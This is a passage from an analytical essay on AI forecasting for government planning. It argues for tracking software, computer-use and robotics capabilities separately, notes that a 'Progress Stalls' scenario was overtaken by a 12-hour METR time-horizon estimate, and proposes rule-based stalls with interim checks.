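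GO-Science has already made a similar split outside capability. Its first scenario set treated job losses as part of how widely people use AI, and its second separated the two so that readers would not confuse them. In the second set, Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for labour displacement and Take-Off scores 5, so a plan for unemployment benefits would look very different in each. The same reasoning supports separating office software from robots.

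The conditions also limit how finely to divide a track. A transport ministry may need separate tracks for driving and handling objects, since self-driving lorries could arrive long before robots that load them. The labour ministry needs that distinction only if it plans to retrain people as drivers. If nobody can describe a decision that depends on the difference, the two abilities can share a track.

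### Updating one track at a time

One track of a scenario can go out of date while the others still hold. In the Progress Stalls scenario, which Hobbs and colleagues published in February 2026, each time horizon doubles only once more, so the software horizon rises from 137 minutes to about four hours and stays there through 2030. METR estimated a software horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released the same month.

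A different starting value doesn't correct the figure. The paper also gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, perhaps a mistake for 2 hours and 17 minutes (137 minutes), but doubling even 217 minutes gives only a little over seven hours. Actual progress was also faster than in the paper's other scenarios. Starting in mid-2025, the formula for Progress Accelerates would not reach 12 hours until the autumn of 2026.

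Progress Stalls allows three minutes each for computer use and simulated robotics, both of which started at 1.8 minutes. These figures are harder to check. Computer use has probably passed three minutes, because it needed less than one doubling and was doubling every four months in 2025. But this estimate relies on the trend that the scenario assumes will stop. AI agents have since carried out long attacks on simulated networks, though that is closer to software engineering than to operating ordinary programs on a screen.

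The three-minute limit may still hold for robotics. GPT-6 Astra was good at picking up rigid objects but never managed to insert the plug, a task that takes a person a few seconds. These results don't show whether the limit still holds, because they are success rates rather than time horizons and come from real robots, whereas the limit applies to a simulated arm. Settling the question would require repeating METR's 2025 comparison using current models.

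The software result refutes Progress Stalls if all seven of its figures have to be right. Whether it also counts against the other forecasts, such as robotics, depends on how closely the tracks are linked. Under the fixed-gap assumption, the robotics forecast fails too, because software could not have advanced so far unless the common level had risen and raised robotics with it. If the tracks are independent, the robotics forecast is unaffected. If they are partly linked, a stall in robotics becomes less likely but still possible, as in the invented milestones, where success in coding raised the chance of success in robotics from 40 to 50 percent.

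The labour ministry should therefore stop using the four-hour figure but keep a future in which robots stop improving. The paper's variant AI as a Narrow Tool, in which AI improves at tasks such as coding while most other abilities do not, is closer to such a future than the main scenario is. The written description of Progress Stalls, in which AI can do tasks that take people hours but remains unreliable, has also held up better than the scenario's numbers. AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours arguably still fits that description.

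GO-Science tries to avoid the problem by describing broad outcomes for 2030, such as where people still have an advantage over AI, instead of following individual models. Broad descriptions last longer, but it is harder to tell when they have failed. Another solution is to write a stall as a rule instead of a number. The rule "The horizon doubles once after the stall begins, then stops" would give a horizon of 24 hours for a software stall that began in February 2026, and a longer horizon for a later stall. Such a rule also fits a possibility Hobbs and colleagues mention, that AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus.

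Each track then needs a latest measurement, its date, and a result that would prompt a revision. A forecast that sets an upper limit can be proved wrong early, as the four-hour one was, but a forecast that AI will reach at least a certain level by 2030 can't be proved wrong before 2030 unless it also has interim targets. For robotics, the ministry could track how many hours of practice robots need in real buildings. If that number falls much faster than expected, the ministry could shorten the robotics lag without having to change the coding dates.
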